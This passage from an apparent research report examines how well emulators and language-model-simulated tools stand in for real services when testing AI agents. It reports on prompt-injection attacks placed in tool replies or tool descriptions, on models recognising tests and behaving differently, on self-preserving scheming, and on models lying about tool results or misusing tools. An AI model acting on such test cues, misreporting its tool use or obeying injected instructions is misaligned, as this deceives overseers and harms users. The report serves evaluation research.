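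Weaknesses in ET's inputs also affect its results. The evaluation assumed a complete and current list of the APIs that differ between the emulator and the cloud, which someone has to maintain. The sequence record compares responses, so it could list a test that restored an empty container as safe unless the test later read the container. ET has to run each test entirely in the emulator or entirely in the cloud, because copying state between them partway through would add a lot of overhead.

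Emulators may save little money when the cloud service is cheap. Running the Orleans tests 500 times on Azure cost $74.50, or about 15 cents a run. A team with similarly low costs might run the whole suite on the cloud before each release, as the researchers suggest, and use the emulator for quick checks in between.

### What the 37% leaves out

The fuzzer used only the Python SDKs, which Mazhar attributes to limited cloud credits. The researchers tested basic functions but not performance, crash recovery, or faults such as request timeouts. They don't claim to have found every discrepancy, and they advise readers to look at the overall trends rather than the exact numbers.

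The study also covered only five services, all of which store data and belong to the two largest cloud providers. Mazhar and colleagues suspect that emulators of smaller providers' services could be worse. The study has no figures for email, chat, calendars or payments, the services an office agent mostly uses.

### Emulators since the study

AI evaluations already use the same emulators. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written code for setting up cloud resources, replaced real AWS entirely with LocalStack. The change removed variation caused by each AWS account's settings and restrictions, but code that LocalStack wrongly accepts can now count as correct.

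Permission checks in emulators have improved. According to LocalStack's *IAM Policy Enforcement*, the AWS emulator can evaluate several kinds of permission rule together and name the rule that blocked a request. This feature is off by default, and without it any caller can use every API, so some of the authorisation gap comes from configuration.

According to Microsoft's *Use the Azurite emulator for local Azure Storage development*, when a program signs in with an access token, Azurite checks who issued the token and whether it has expired, but not its signature or permissions. A program with a read-only token could therefore delete a file. The guide also says that Azurite's error messages may differ from Azure's but its status codes match. In the study, however, 25 of Azurite's 34 discrepancies were calls that succeeded on either Azurite or Azure and failed on the other, so their status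 codes did not match.

LocalStack now has its own Azure emulator. According to LocalStack's *Storage Account*, the emulator verifies signed keys and the permissions attached to shared links, but it checks only that an access token of the kind just described is present.

An emulator can become inaccurate without any change to its own code if the live service changes. Microsoft's *Azure Storage APIs gain Entra ID and RBAC support* (2025) announced that several storage APIs would accept Entra ID sign-in and that their responses to unauthorised callers had changed. The APIs had previously returned "not found" to anyone who tried to sign in that way, so an emulator that still does this no longer matches the service.

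*LocalStack for AWS Drops Community Edition Raising Developer Concerns* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that LocalStack replaced its free open-source edition with a single version that requires registration. A user's access token now determines which services the emulator offers (LocalStack, 2026), so two teams running the same version may have different services available. A team that stays on an old version to avoid registering keeps that version's discrepancies while AWS continues to change.

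Floci, an open-source emulator launched in March 2026, covers AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Its intended uses include sandboxes for AI agents, according to Quarkus, a Java software project that interviewed Floci's developer. He stressed that it is not meant to replace a real cloud account in production.

Some companies build their own emulators of office services. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes clones of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google services, which let the company run thousands of test scenarios an hour. Willison, a software developer who saw a demonstration, notes that the product under test manages user permissions across connected services. The clones' handling of permissions is therefore especially important, but we can't infer its accuracy from the study's figures for storage services.

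### Emulators generated from documentation

Hand-built emulators tend to lag behind cloud providers in the number of APIs they support. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that Moto, an emulator that LocalStack is built on, covered 236 of 731 APIs in four AWS services (32%), and only 5 of the 45 in AWS's Network Firewall.

One proposal is to have a language model build the emulator from the provider's documentation. The model describes each cloud resource as a state machine rather than writing free-form code. Each description lists the facts to store about the resource, the calls that can change them, and the conditions for each call. For a public internet address, the facts might include its region and the network device attached to it, and the call that deletes the address would require that no device is attached. A hand-written program then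 runs these descriptions. Automatic checks reject obvious mistakes, such as a call that should only read data but changes it.

The last step, which they call alignment, is a differential test. The system generates short call sequences that exercise each condition, runs them on both the emulator and the real cloud, and has the model correct any differences. Mazhar and colleagues used this method to grade finished emulators, but here it helps build one.

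The prototype covered all 45 firewall APIs, and its responses matched AWS's in 11 of the 12 call sequences tested. When the same language model wrote an emulator directly as code, without the state machines, only 3 of the 12 matched. That emulator would, for example, delete a private network that still had an internet gateway in it, which AWS refuses to do. The researchers note that an existing hand-built emulator has the same fault.

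Twelve sequences are too few to establish an accuracy rate, and a mock can cover an API without imitating it correctly. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that generates mocks from API specifications for less than $0.20 per service. The system can repeat a test while varying the mock's behaviour, including failures, and it uncovered 119 distinct server errors across ten benchmark services. Those errors show that the mocks are good at triggering bugs in the software under test, but they don't show how closely the mocks match a live service.

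Documentation also has gaps. Where it does not describe how a call behaves, Bhatnagar and colleagues' emulator depends entirely on the alignment step, which requires access to the live cloud. They focus alignment on the most frequently used calls and do not promise complete coverage.

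## Can a language model stand in for the tools?

An LLM-simulated tool, unlike an emulator, has no code that determines its replies. Testers can therefore simulate a service from little more than its documentation, but the replies are not guaranteed to match the real service or be consistent with each other. In Zhang's *MIRAGE* study, the share of scenarios with the right values fell from 93% to 18% when the model could not read the service's source code.

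Ruan, Dong and colleagues brought the method into agent safety testing with ToolEmu, described in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). One language model simulated the tools, and another read the finished run and flagged risky actions. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the flagged failures could have happened with real tools.

The other 31.2% is a share of flagged failures, not a false positive rate, which is the share of safe runs that ToolEmu flagged by mistake. Suppose it flagged 100 runs and 31 were mistakes. The false positive rate would be about 3% if the test included 900 safe runs, but 31% if it included only 100. The 68.8% also doesn't measure how many failures ToolEmu missed, which matters more for a safety control because a missed failure can become a false pass.

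### What the simulator receives and remembers

A simulator needs at least the call and a description of the tool. The one in *PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, also receives the task, the user's request and a shortened history of recent calls. Shortening the history can remove information the simulator needs. If the agent shared a file 30 calls ago and that call has dropped out of the history, nothing in the simulator's input shows that the file is shared.

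Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, describe a more elaborate simulator, which lets an agent rehearse a task before it touches the real tools. Gecko handles a call roughly like this:

1. Fixed rules check that the tool exists, that the required arguments are present and that each has the right type.
2. A language model checks whether the arguments make sense. For example, a stock-price tool may need a ticker symbol such as AAPL, and the agent may have supplied the company's name.
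3. If the call passes both checks, a language model writes a reply from the call, the tool's schema and a running summary of what has happened so far.
4. A language model updates the summary. If the cart held three apples and the agent removed one, the summary now gives two.

When the agent finishes, a judge model compares the summary with the user's goal and either accepts the attempt or lists what is still missing. Each new attempt starts from the same saved state, so changes made in a failed attempt don't carry over.

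On a set of multi-turn tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time without rehearsal and 72% after rehearsing in Gecko. Removing the running summary lowered the figure after rehearsal to 68%. When Zhang and colleagues put all of Gecko's jobs into a single prompt, the agent succeeded 58% of the time, which was worse than with no rehearsal.

A simulator can also learn from real traffic. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to make several calls at once, simulates tools with a model fine-tuned on 241,949 real requests and responses. It stores real and simulated replies for reuse, and it injects rate limits and network failures, which are among the conditions that mocks usually leave out. The tester still chooses which errors occur and how often, so a pass shows that a control can handle those errors, but not how often they will occur in production.

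### Contradictions, invented data and unearned success

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can stand in for tools and published examples of their errors. One example was a call to a task-management tool to mark a task as completed. The prompt included the current record, which listed the task as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 returned a message that the task was already complete and left the record unchanged. Two other models also got this call wrong, each for a different invented reason: an unfinished dependency for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a missing task for MiniMax-M2.7.

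Another call requested an analysis of a single stock, Toyota. DeepSeek-V3.2 analysed it correctly but also added Sony, with a full set of made-up averages and a confidence score. An agent that looked up Sony later in the run would find this unrequested record.

The models also enforced rules that the real tool did not have. When a call added three wildlife sightings to a database, the real tool accepted all of them. The study describes the answers of six models, four of which rejected the sightings. DeepSeek-V3.2 called them duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. The other three models rejected ordinary latitudes as invalid. Liu and colleagues argue that in such cases the model has replaced the tool's actual code with its general knowledge of how similar tools behave.

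A refusal invented by the simulator can hide a failed safety control. If the agent tries to share a confidential file and the simulator makes up a reason to refuse, the file stays private and the test passes, even if the control let the call through.

The opposite fault is a simulator that reports success too readily. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had scheduled a workout when the real tool had returned an error. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier simulator, StableToolBench, for answering every call, including invalid ones that a real server would reject. Their own simulator, Gecko, checks calls more strictly. It caught all the formal errors in a set of faulty calls, but only 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, depending on the model that did the checking. Calls with the missed errors would have received a plausible reply, so a control that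 is supposed to react to a refusal from the service would not have been triggered.

### A right reply can hide a wrong state

Liu and colleagues measured these errors on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, they gave the model all the data stored in the environment beforehand, the call itself, and the tool's source code. The model had to predict the reply and list every change to the stored data. They then ran the real code and compared the results with the predictions, so no language model took part in the scoring. A predicted state counted as right only if it matched the real one exactly.

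When a call changed nothing, all seven models gave the right state in 99% to 100% of cases. On the 300 calls that did change something, they were right in only 10% to 23%. Turning on the models' reasoning modes raised the best score to just under 25%.

A larger set, with 100 calls at each number of changes, shows how the scores fall. GLM-5, which had the best reply score in the main test, illustrates the gap between reply and state:

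| Changes to stored data | Right state, range across seven models | Right state, GLM-5 | Exact reply, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 100% | 62% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 71% | 95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 36% | 93% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 27% | 91% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 5% | 85% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 24% | 78% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 2% | 56% |

The large updates that models got right in the main test were mostly repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, so the rise at seven changes is not evidence of skill. Updates to several different kinds of record were much harder. One call checked a one-time login code and had to make five changes, including marking the code as used. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes, so in a simulation built on its answer, the code would work a second time.

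The agent usually sees no sign of the error. On calls with three or more changes, four of the seven models gave a reply that matched the real one word for word in at least half of the cases where they got the state wrong.

Part of the low score comes from the scoring rule. Some tools write the current time into a record, and no model can predict that value without running the code. In the six models for which Liu and colleagues give a breakdown, such values appeared in 23% to 28% of the wrong states on calls with three or more changes. Even if all those states counted as right, none of the six models would score above about 42%.

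In other respects, the test made prediction easier than it would be in practice. The models had the source code and the full state, which a tester simulating Gmail would not have, and each prediction started from the true state, so one mistake could not cause the next. However, the environments were synthetic, and the result may not carry over to simulators of commercial services. Newer models may also score higher, since the seven tested were from GPT-5.4's generation and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

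The 93% in *MIRAGE*, where the model also had source code, came from comparing replies, while *EnvSimBench* compared everything in storage. This difference may help explain why the results seem to conflict. The *MIRAGE* figure is a rough guide for tests that check only what the agent was told, but the *EnvSimBench* results are more relevant when a control later reads the stored record.

### Having the model write the tool

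A language model can also write a program that imitates the tool, and the program then answers the calls. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, did this for personal and workplace applications, including Slack, Instagram and the office suite Lark. In this report's terms, the result is an emulator developed by a language model.

They first made valid calls to the real services from test accounts. A language model then altered those calls to provoke errors, for instance by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory values, and the researchers sent these to the services too. The model used the calls and replies to write a Python program for each tool, along with code to store and update the data. Bhatnagar and colleagues built their cloud emulator in a similar way but started from the documentation.

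Wang and colleagues tested all 14 simulated Lark tools against 50 real calls, half of them successful and half failed. They rebuilt the state Lark was in before each call so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a mismatch.

| | Simulator built from real calls | Simulator built from documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that also succeeded | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Real failures that also failed | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
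| Overall agreement | 94% | 58% |

The version built from documentation barely beat random guessing, which would have scored 50% because half of the calls had succeeded. It often erred in both directions, rejecting 13 valid calls and accepting 8 invalid ones. Its error messages were generic, while the better simulator reproduced Lark's own codes and formats.

The 94% agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one application and 50 calls, so the true rate could be as low as about 83%. It also measures only whether a call succeeded or failed, and *EnvSimBench* shows that a simulator can get this right and still store the wrong data. Keeping the data in code should reduce that risk, because a program applies the same update every time, but the agreement figure doesn't show whether it does.

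### Forecasting how a model will behave in use

Williams and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by checking forecasts from simulated use against real use. Their method, deployment simulation, borrows its scenarios from real conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
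2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. Have a grading model label each response for the known kinds. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's use. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model writes, such as harassment, sexual content or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine concern its conduct, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned or claiming to work in the background.

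The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a behaviour that occurs 30 times per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 20 or 45. Individual categories varied a great deal, as these rates per 100,000 responses show:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error |
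|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7-fold |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold |

The simulation was best at predicting large changes, which are the ones a tester would most want to predict. The model's lies about tools tripled between the two releases, and the simulation predicted nearly all of the increase. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts did so for 7.

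The simulation did less well when compared with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories and had no advantage overall. Many rates had hardly changed between releases, so the old rate was already a good prediction in those categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by 1.5-fold or more, the simulation was closer in 8.

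Calculator hacking (using the browser tool for arithmetic while acting as if searching) is the exception. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall sharply, but the rate tripled. Using the old rate as the prediction would have given an error of about 3-fold instead of 21-fold. The simulation was more useful for discovering the behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search later found it in a simulated release of that model.

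The team made some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone looked at the real results. The team could not have used those results in the revision, but the revision did change the predictions.

Outside testers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, still small enough to give outsiders a rough idea of which problems are common.

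### Why the worst forecasts missed

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation treats the model differently from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by measuring GPT-5.4 in three ways:

- in production
- in the simulation, continuing conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.4
- in the simulation, continuing conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2

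The first two rates use the same model and the same kind of conversation, so a gap between them comes from the simulated environment. The last two differ only in the conversations, which must therefore account for any gap between them. The actual forecast compares the last rate with the first, so it contains both errors. These errors are ratios, so they multiply. If the environment halved a rate and the conversations doubled it, the errors would cancel out and the forecast would look perfect.

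The environment caused most of the error in the largest misses. A perfect environment would have left no error above about 2.5-fold, so the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking must include an environment error of at least 8-fold.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in sampling, which they have since fixed. Tools whose answers depend on the outside world are another possible cause, and calculator hacking does involve the browser. The study doesn't separate the two, but it shows that an environment can look right and still change the rate of one behaviour by a large factor, while the rates of most others stay close.

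### Telling simulated conversations from real ones

In the detection test described earlier, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.38% of production conversations and nearly all runs from traditional evaluations as tests. OpenAI reports that it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests. The traditional evaluations were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Simulated conversations lack these cues because they begin with a real user's words.

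Two other measures show the same pattern. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs from traditional alignment evaluations. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 0.12% of production conversations and 62% to 76% of the evaluation runs. In simulated conversations, each of the three measures was within a factor of 2.6 of its production rate.

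A simulation can also have too few errors. Models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, according to a reply under Williams and colleagues' forum post about the study. This is the reply's explanation for why such remarks were rarer in the simulated conversations than in real ones. A slightly lower rate of suspicion may therefore mean that the simulation lacks the ordinary failures of real tools.

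### Simulated tools for coding agents

The chat forecasts provide little evidence about agents that make long sequences of tool calls. A coding agent can make hundreds of calls in one run, and later calls depend on files it changed earlier. Williams and colleagues tested their LLM tool simulator on this harder case, using about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by the company's employees. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original runs. In the simulated runs, GPT-5.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4 generated the responses to its tool calls.

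They gave the simulator four kinds of added information:

- The original run. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any error that happened at the time.
- A copy of the code as it stood on the day, in a container. The simulator can run a command there and report what actually happens.
- A searchable database of past tool calls and their responses, taken from other conversations.
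- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

A judge model, also based on GPT-5.4, then read pairs of runs with the same beginning, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs when the simulation used none of the added information, and in 49.5% when it used all four kinds. Guessing would give 50%. Each kind that the researchers tested on its own also raised the figure.

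This is a large improvement, and the 11.6% shows that the judge could spot a poor simulation. But much of the gain came from letting the simulator run commands on the real code, which makes it partly a local copy of the real tool. A tester who has only the documentation for someone else's payment service is closer to the 11.6% case. The judge may also miss the same problems as the simulator, since both were GPT-5.4 and the researchers tuned both prompts over eight rounds.

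There is some evidence beyond the judge's opinion. When GPT-5.4 played the agent in the simulation, its rates of misbehaviour matched those in its real coding runs "just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words. But the simulator held the same model's original run, and Williams and colleagues note that this helps less when a new model takes a different path. They published forecasts of how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, but no real rates to compare them with. Only the chat forecasts have been checked against a new model's behaviour in production.

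OpenAI has kept using the method. Its GPT-5.5 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) includes forecasts based on GPT-5.4 conversations, with a warning that both the traffic and how OpenAI processes it change over time. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 card has separate forecasts for ChatGPT and for internal use.

### What a fooled judge cannot check

The judge read only the record of each run, which leaves out much of what a safety control depends on. The 49.5% is therefore not enough to conclude that the simulated tools behaved like the real ones.

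Suppose the agent's account has permission to read a folder but not to change it, and the agent tries to delete a file there. The real service would refuse, but the simulator reports success. Both replies look normal, and the judge may be unable to tell from the record which is correct for this account.

Side effects are just as hard to see. Any judge that reads only replies would miss the cases in *EnvSimBench* where the reply was exact but the state was wrong. Even with real tools, a judge model can miss a failed task. Zhang and colleagues had one assess runs whose outcomes they already knew, and it passed 12.5% of the failed attempts, at the same rate with real and simulated tools.

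Rare errors barely affect the score. Suppose the real service returns an unusual refusal in one run out of 1,000 and the simulator never does. A judge that recognised every such refusal and guessed on the rest would mistake the simulated run for the real one 49.95% of the time. It would take about four million pairs to distinguish that rate from 50%. The chat forecasts have a similar limit, since OpenAI does not expect them to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

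Before it decides whether to block a call, the file-sharing control from earlier checks whether the file store labels the pricing plan confidential. A language model standing in for the file store has no label to look up. It will probably report that the plan is confidential, because pricing plans usually are, and the control will block the call. The test will then pass without revealing that the real file has no label.

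For tools that rely on hidden or changing data, Zhang and colleagues recommend sending read-only calls to the real service and simulating only the calls that change something. The control would then read the real label, and nothing the agent did could leak the file. But if the agent shares the plan with Dana in the simulation and the control then checks the real store to see who has access, Dana will not be on the list. The test setup therefore has to track the simulated changes and add them to the real answers, and the *EnvSimBench* scores are a good reason to use ordinary code for this.

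## Do agents behave differently when their tools are simulated?

Agents can behave differently when their tools are simulated, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. An agent may work out that it is being tested and change its behaviour, or the simulation may lack the situation in which it would go wrong. Suppose the file-sharing assistant never leaks the pricing plan in a mock. It may have guessed from the name "Example Corp" that it was in a test and been more careful. Or the mock's address book may list only one Dana, while the real address book lists two and the agent sometimes picks the wrong person. A more convincing company name would help with only the first problem.

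### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell evaluation from deployment. It summarises an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), who tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Agent transcripts contain both tool replies and conversation, which may be why they were easier to classify, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

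*EvalDetectBench* found that scores change with the wording of the question put to each model and with which model wrote the transcripts. But other methods also find that models can tell tests from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In all six models tested, a probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect tests better, so a newer, larger model may detect a mock that seemed convincing to an earlier one.

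Models can also reason about being tested without being prompted to. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that Claude 3 Opus did so during an information-retrieval task.

### Cues that come from the tools

The data in a mock can look artificial. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data an agent reads. The benchmark's simulated user is Emma Johnson of Blue Sparrow Tech. All the emails, calendars, files and bank records in its first version came to 136 kilobytes, less than many people's inboxes gain in a day. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page describes a later version in which one task involves the website www.my-website-234.com and another involves a bank account number in the international IBAN format with an American country code, although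 American banks do not issue IBANs. A model could notice these details, but they don't prove that any model became suspicious.

The tools' behaviour can also suggest to an agent that its environment is simulated. For example, a stub might report success for a file that the agent has just searched for and failed to find. Azurite, the storage emulator discussed earlier, finishes a deletion before it replies, whereas real services take time to complete one. An email account with no newsletters, old drafts or half-finished threads is also unusual.

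*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal definition that covers such cases. An agent is evaluation-aware if its choice of action depends on a signal that carries information about whether it is being tested. The signal need not be conclusive. A difference in "interaction noise" is enough, and a mock that never times out would create one. But adding errors does not necessarily make a mock more convincing. In the study by Baek and colleagues, the agent that invented flight reservations decided it was in a demo because a website failed to open.

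Some testers now try to remove these cues. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), harmful tools log the call and change only local data, but their output doesn't reveal this to the agent. Language-model judges checked each environment beforehand for signs that it was simulated.

An agent may recognise a test from its tools or from the task, and the fix depends on which. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, collected records of the institute's own staff using the coding agent Claude Code for real work, which let the researchers separate cues in the task from cues in the environment. If a real task looks like a test only after someone moves it into the simulated environment, the environment needs to be more realistic. Better mocks won't help when an invented task looks suspicious in every environment.

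### Does recognising a test change what the agent does?

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* therefore measures only a model's capability to recognise tests, not its propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion. A high detection score is a reason to be cautious about a safety test's result, but it doesn't measure how far off that result is.

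The most direct evidence of an effect comes from changing a model's internal signal of whether it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2026) on a model organism, a model trained to have a trait that researchers want to study. They steered the model towards "deployment" by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity as it ran. Its behaviour in tests then became more like its behaviour in deployment, even though the cue that it was in a test was still there. The experiment shows that the signal can control behaviour, but because the model was specially trained, it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

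Steering experiments on safety behaviour are also hard to interpret because the pattern that represents "this is a test" can overlap with the one that makes a model refuse requests. Suppressing it might make the model more compliant without changing whether it thinks it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* points out that if awareness and safety change together, the experiment cannot show whether the model became less safe because it stopped recognising the test or because the intervention weakened refusal directly.

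People usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, which would produce false passes. But it could also misbehave because the scenario seems to call for it, and the test would then overstate the danger. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misbehaviour in tests is a performance for the researchers. In its experiments on the model GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening features linked to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised the model's awareness of being evaluated about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. These experiments measured awareness, so they do not establish how often models misbehave to suit the scenario.

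An agent may also behave differently with mocked tools because it generalises badly. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* distinguishes this incidental dependence on test cues from strategic dependence, in which the agent pursues different aims in different settings. An agent that has learned to handle neat, complete records may mishandle messy ones without any notion of being tested. The mock result is wrong in both cases, and when the dependence is incidental, there is no obvious rule for whether it overstates or understates the agent's safety.

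As a precaution, testers often discard runs in which the agent mentions a test. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* does this by having a judge model read each run's private reasoning, and calls the method "conservative rather than foolproof" because an agent can know it is being tested without writing it down. Discarding runs can also leave some tasks under-represented if agents suspect a test more often in those tasks, so testers should report how many runs they dropped from each task.

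The scripted calls suggested earlier help less if the control is a language model that reads the agent's messages, because that model sees the same placeholder names as the agent.

### What a simple environment leaves out

Even an agent that doesn't suspect it is being tested can pass because the test gives it no opportunity to fail. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Hopman and colleagues (2026), who measured how often agents schemed in realistic settings, for instance by acting to preserve themselves. Removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%. A tester whose mock omitted that tool would have concluded that the agent was nearly harmless.

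Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks in the survey, 26 give agents only a fixed, limited set of tools. Li and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell a safe agent from one that lacked the power to do harm.

Even when the tools are all there, a test may present a danger in only one place. AgentDojo normally puts its malicious instructions in tool replies. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put exactly the same text either there or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before it chooses a tool. They kept the tasks, tools and scoring the same. For some of the 13 models, the share of attacks that succeeded changed enormously:

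| Model | Attack in tool reply | Attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 ranked in a different order on tool replies than on tool descriptions. Testing only tool replies understated the worse of a model's two scores by a median of just 1.4 percentage points, but by an average of 9.1, largely because of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both the replies and the descriptions were simulated, so these results don't compare mocked tools with live ones. They still matter for mocked tests because testers usually write the tool descriptions themselves, while a deployed agent may read descriptions written by strangers.

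The kind of failure testers look for can matter as much as where the attack is placed. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested attacks that push a model towards an outcome close to what the user asked for. On language tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the hardest model to push into a wrong answer, while Claude Opus 5 was the hardest to push into a harmful one. A mock that checks only for harmful outcomes would miss an agent that books the wrong date.

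### What the survey of 40 benchmarks can support

Li and colleagues classify 34 of their 40 benchmarks as sandboxed, meaning that agents use real or structured tool interfaces in isolation. Of the other six, four are containerised, one uses live systems and one uses LLM-simulated tools.

The survey appears to mislabel at least one benchmark. It lists AgentDojo as containerised, but Debenedetti and colleagues describe its inbox, calendar and other data as Python objects that Python functions read and change, which makes it a small emulator. According to Inspect Evals, the US AI Safety Institute later added some tasks that do need a container, but the survey's run of the benchmark excluded them. Reclassifying AgentDojo leaves only three containerised benchmarks, which strengthens the survey's point that realistic tests are scarce.

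Li and colleagues tested whether benchmarks agree with one another by running 12 models on AgentDojo, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, and taking scores for a fourth benchmark, ODCV-Bench, from its published results. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when the rankings are identical. Across the 11 models with complete results, they report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), no better than chance.

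This result probably depends on a reversed column in the survey. The survey lists a 100% attack success rate on AgentDojo for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the lowest rate for Grok 4.20, which did worst on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. But Sakib and colleagues made 403 attempts to attack GPT-5.4 through AgentDojo's tool replies, and none succeeded. Inspect Evals lists a success rate of 8.5% against the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its version of AgentDojo also has a "security" score for avoiding the attacker's goal, so the survey may have printed the share of attacks resisted as the share that succeeded. Li and colleagues defend the 100% figures by arguing that very capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, but this is hard to reconcile with the other results.

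Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W from 0.19 to 0.56 (p of about 0.01), recalculated from the survey's rounded scores with an allowance for ties. Grok 4.20 then ranks last of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Excluding Grok 4.20 lowers W to about 0.48, and chance could explain that much agreement. InjecAgent barely distinguishes the models, since ten of the 11 scored zero on it. The data are therefore too sparse to show strong agreement between the rankings, but they don't show that the rankings are unrelated either.

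Even if W were truly 0.10, that would be little evidence about mocks, because the four benchmarks test different things. One tests whether a model obeys harmful requests, two test whether it resists injected instructions, and one tests whether it breaks rules to meet a target. A model could do well on one and badly on another even if the tools were perfectly realistic.

The survey also claims that more realistic benchmarks consistently report more unsafe behaviour. If true, this would mean that simple mocks make agents look safer than they are. The main evidence is that OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of safety-vulnerable tasks, whereas ToolEmu, which simulates tools with an LLM, found failures in 23.9% of cases. But the 23.9% is for the safest agent that ToolEmu tested, while the 50% to 86% is a range across agents. The two benchmarks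 also used different tasks, models and scoring methods. The survey's own descriptions include exceptions, such as Agent Security Bench, a sandboxed benchmark in which the highest average attack success rate was 84.3%.

Greater realism could raise or lower the rate of harm. A fuller environment gives an agent more chances to do harm, but it is also harder to use, and an agent that gets lost does less damage. WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, calls this "security by incompetence". Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often weren't capable enough to finish the attacker's task. This protection should shrink as agents improve.

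### The same web agent on cached and live sites

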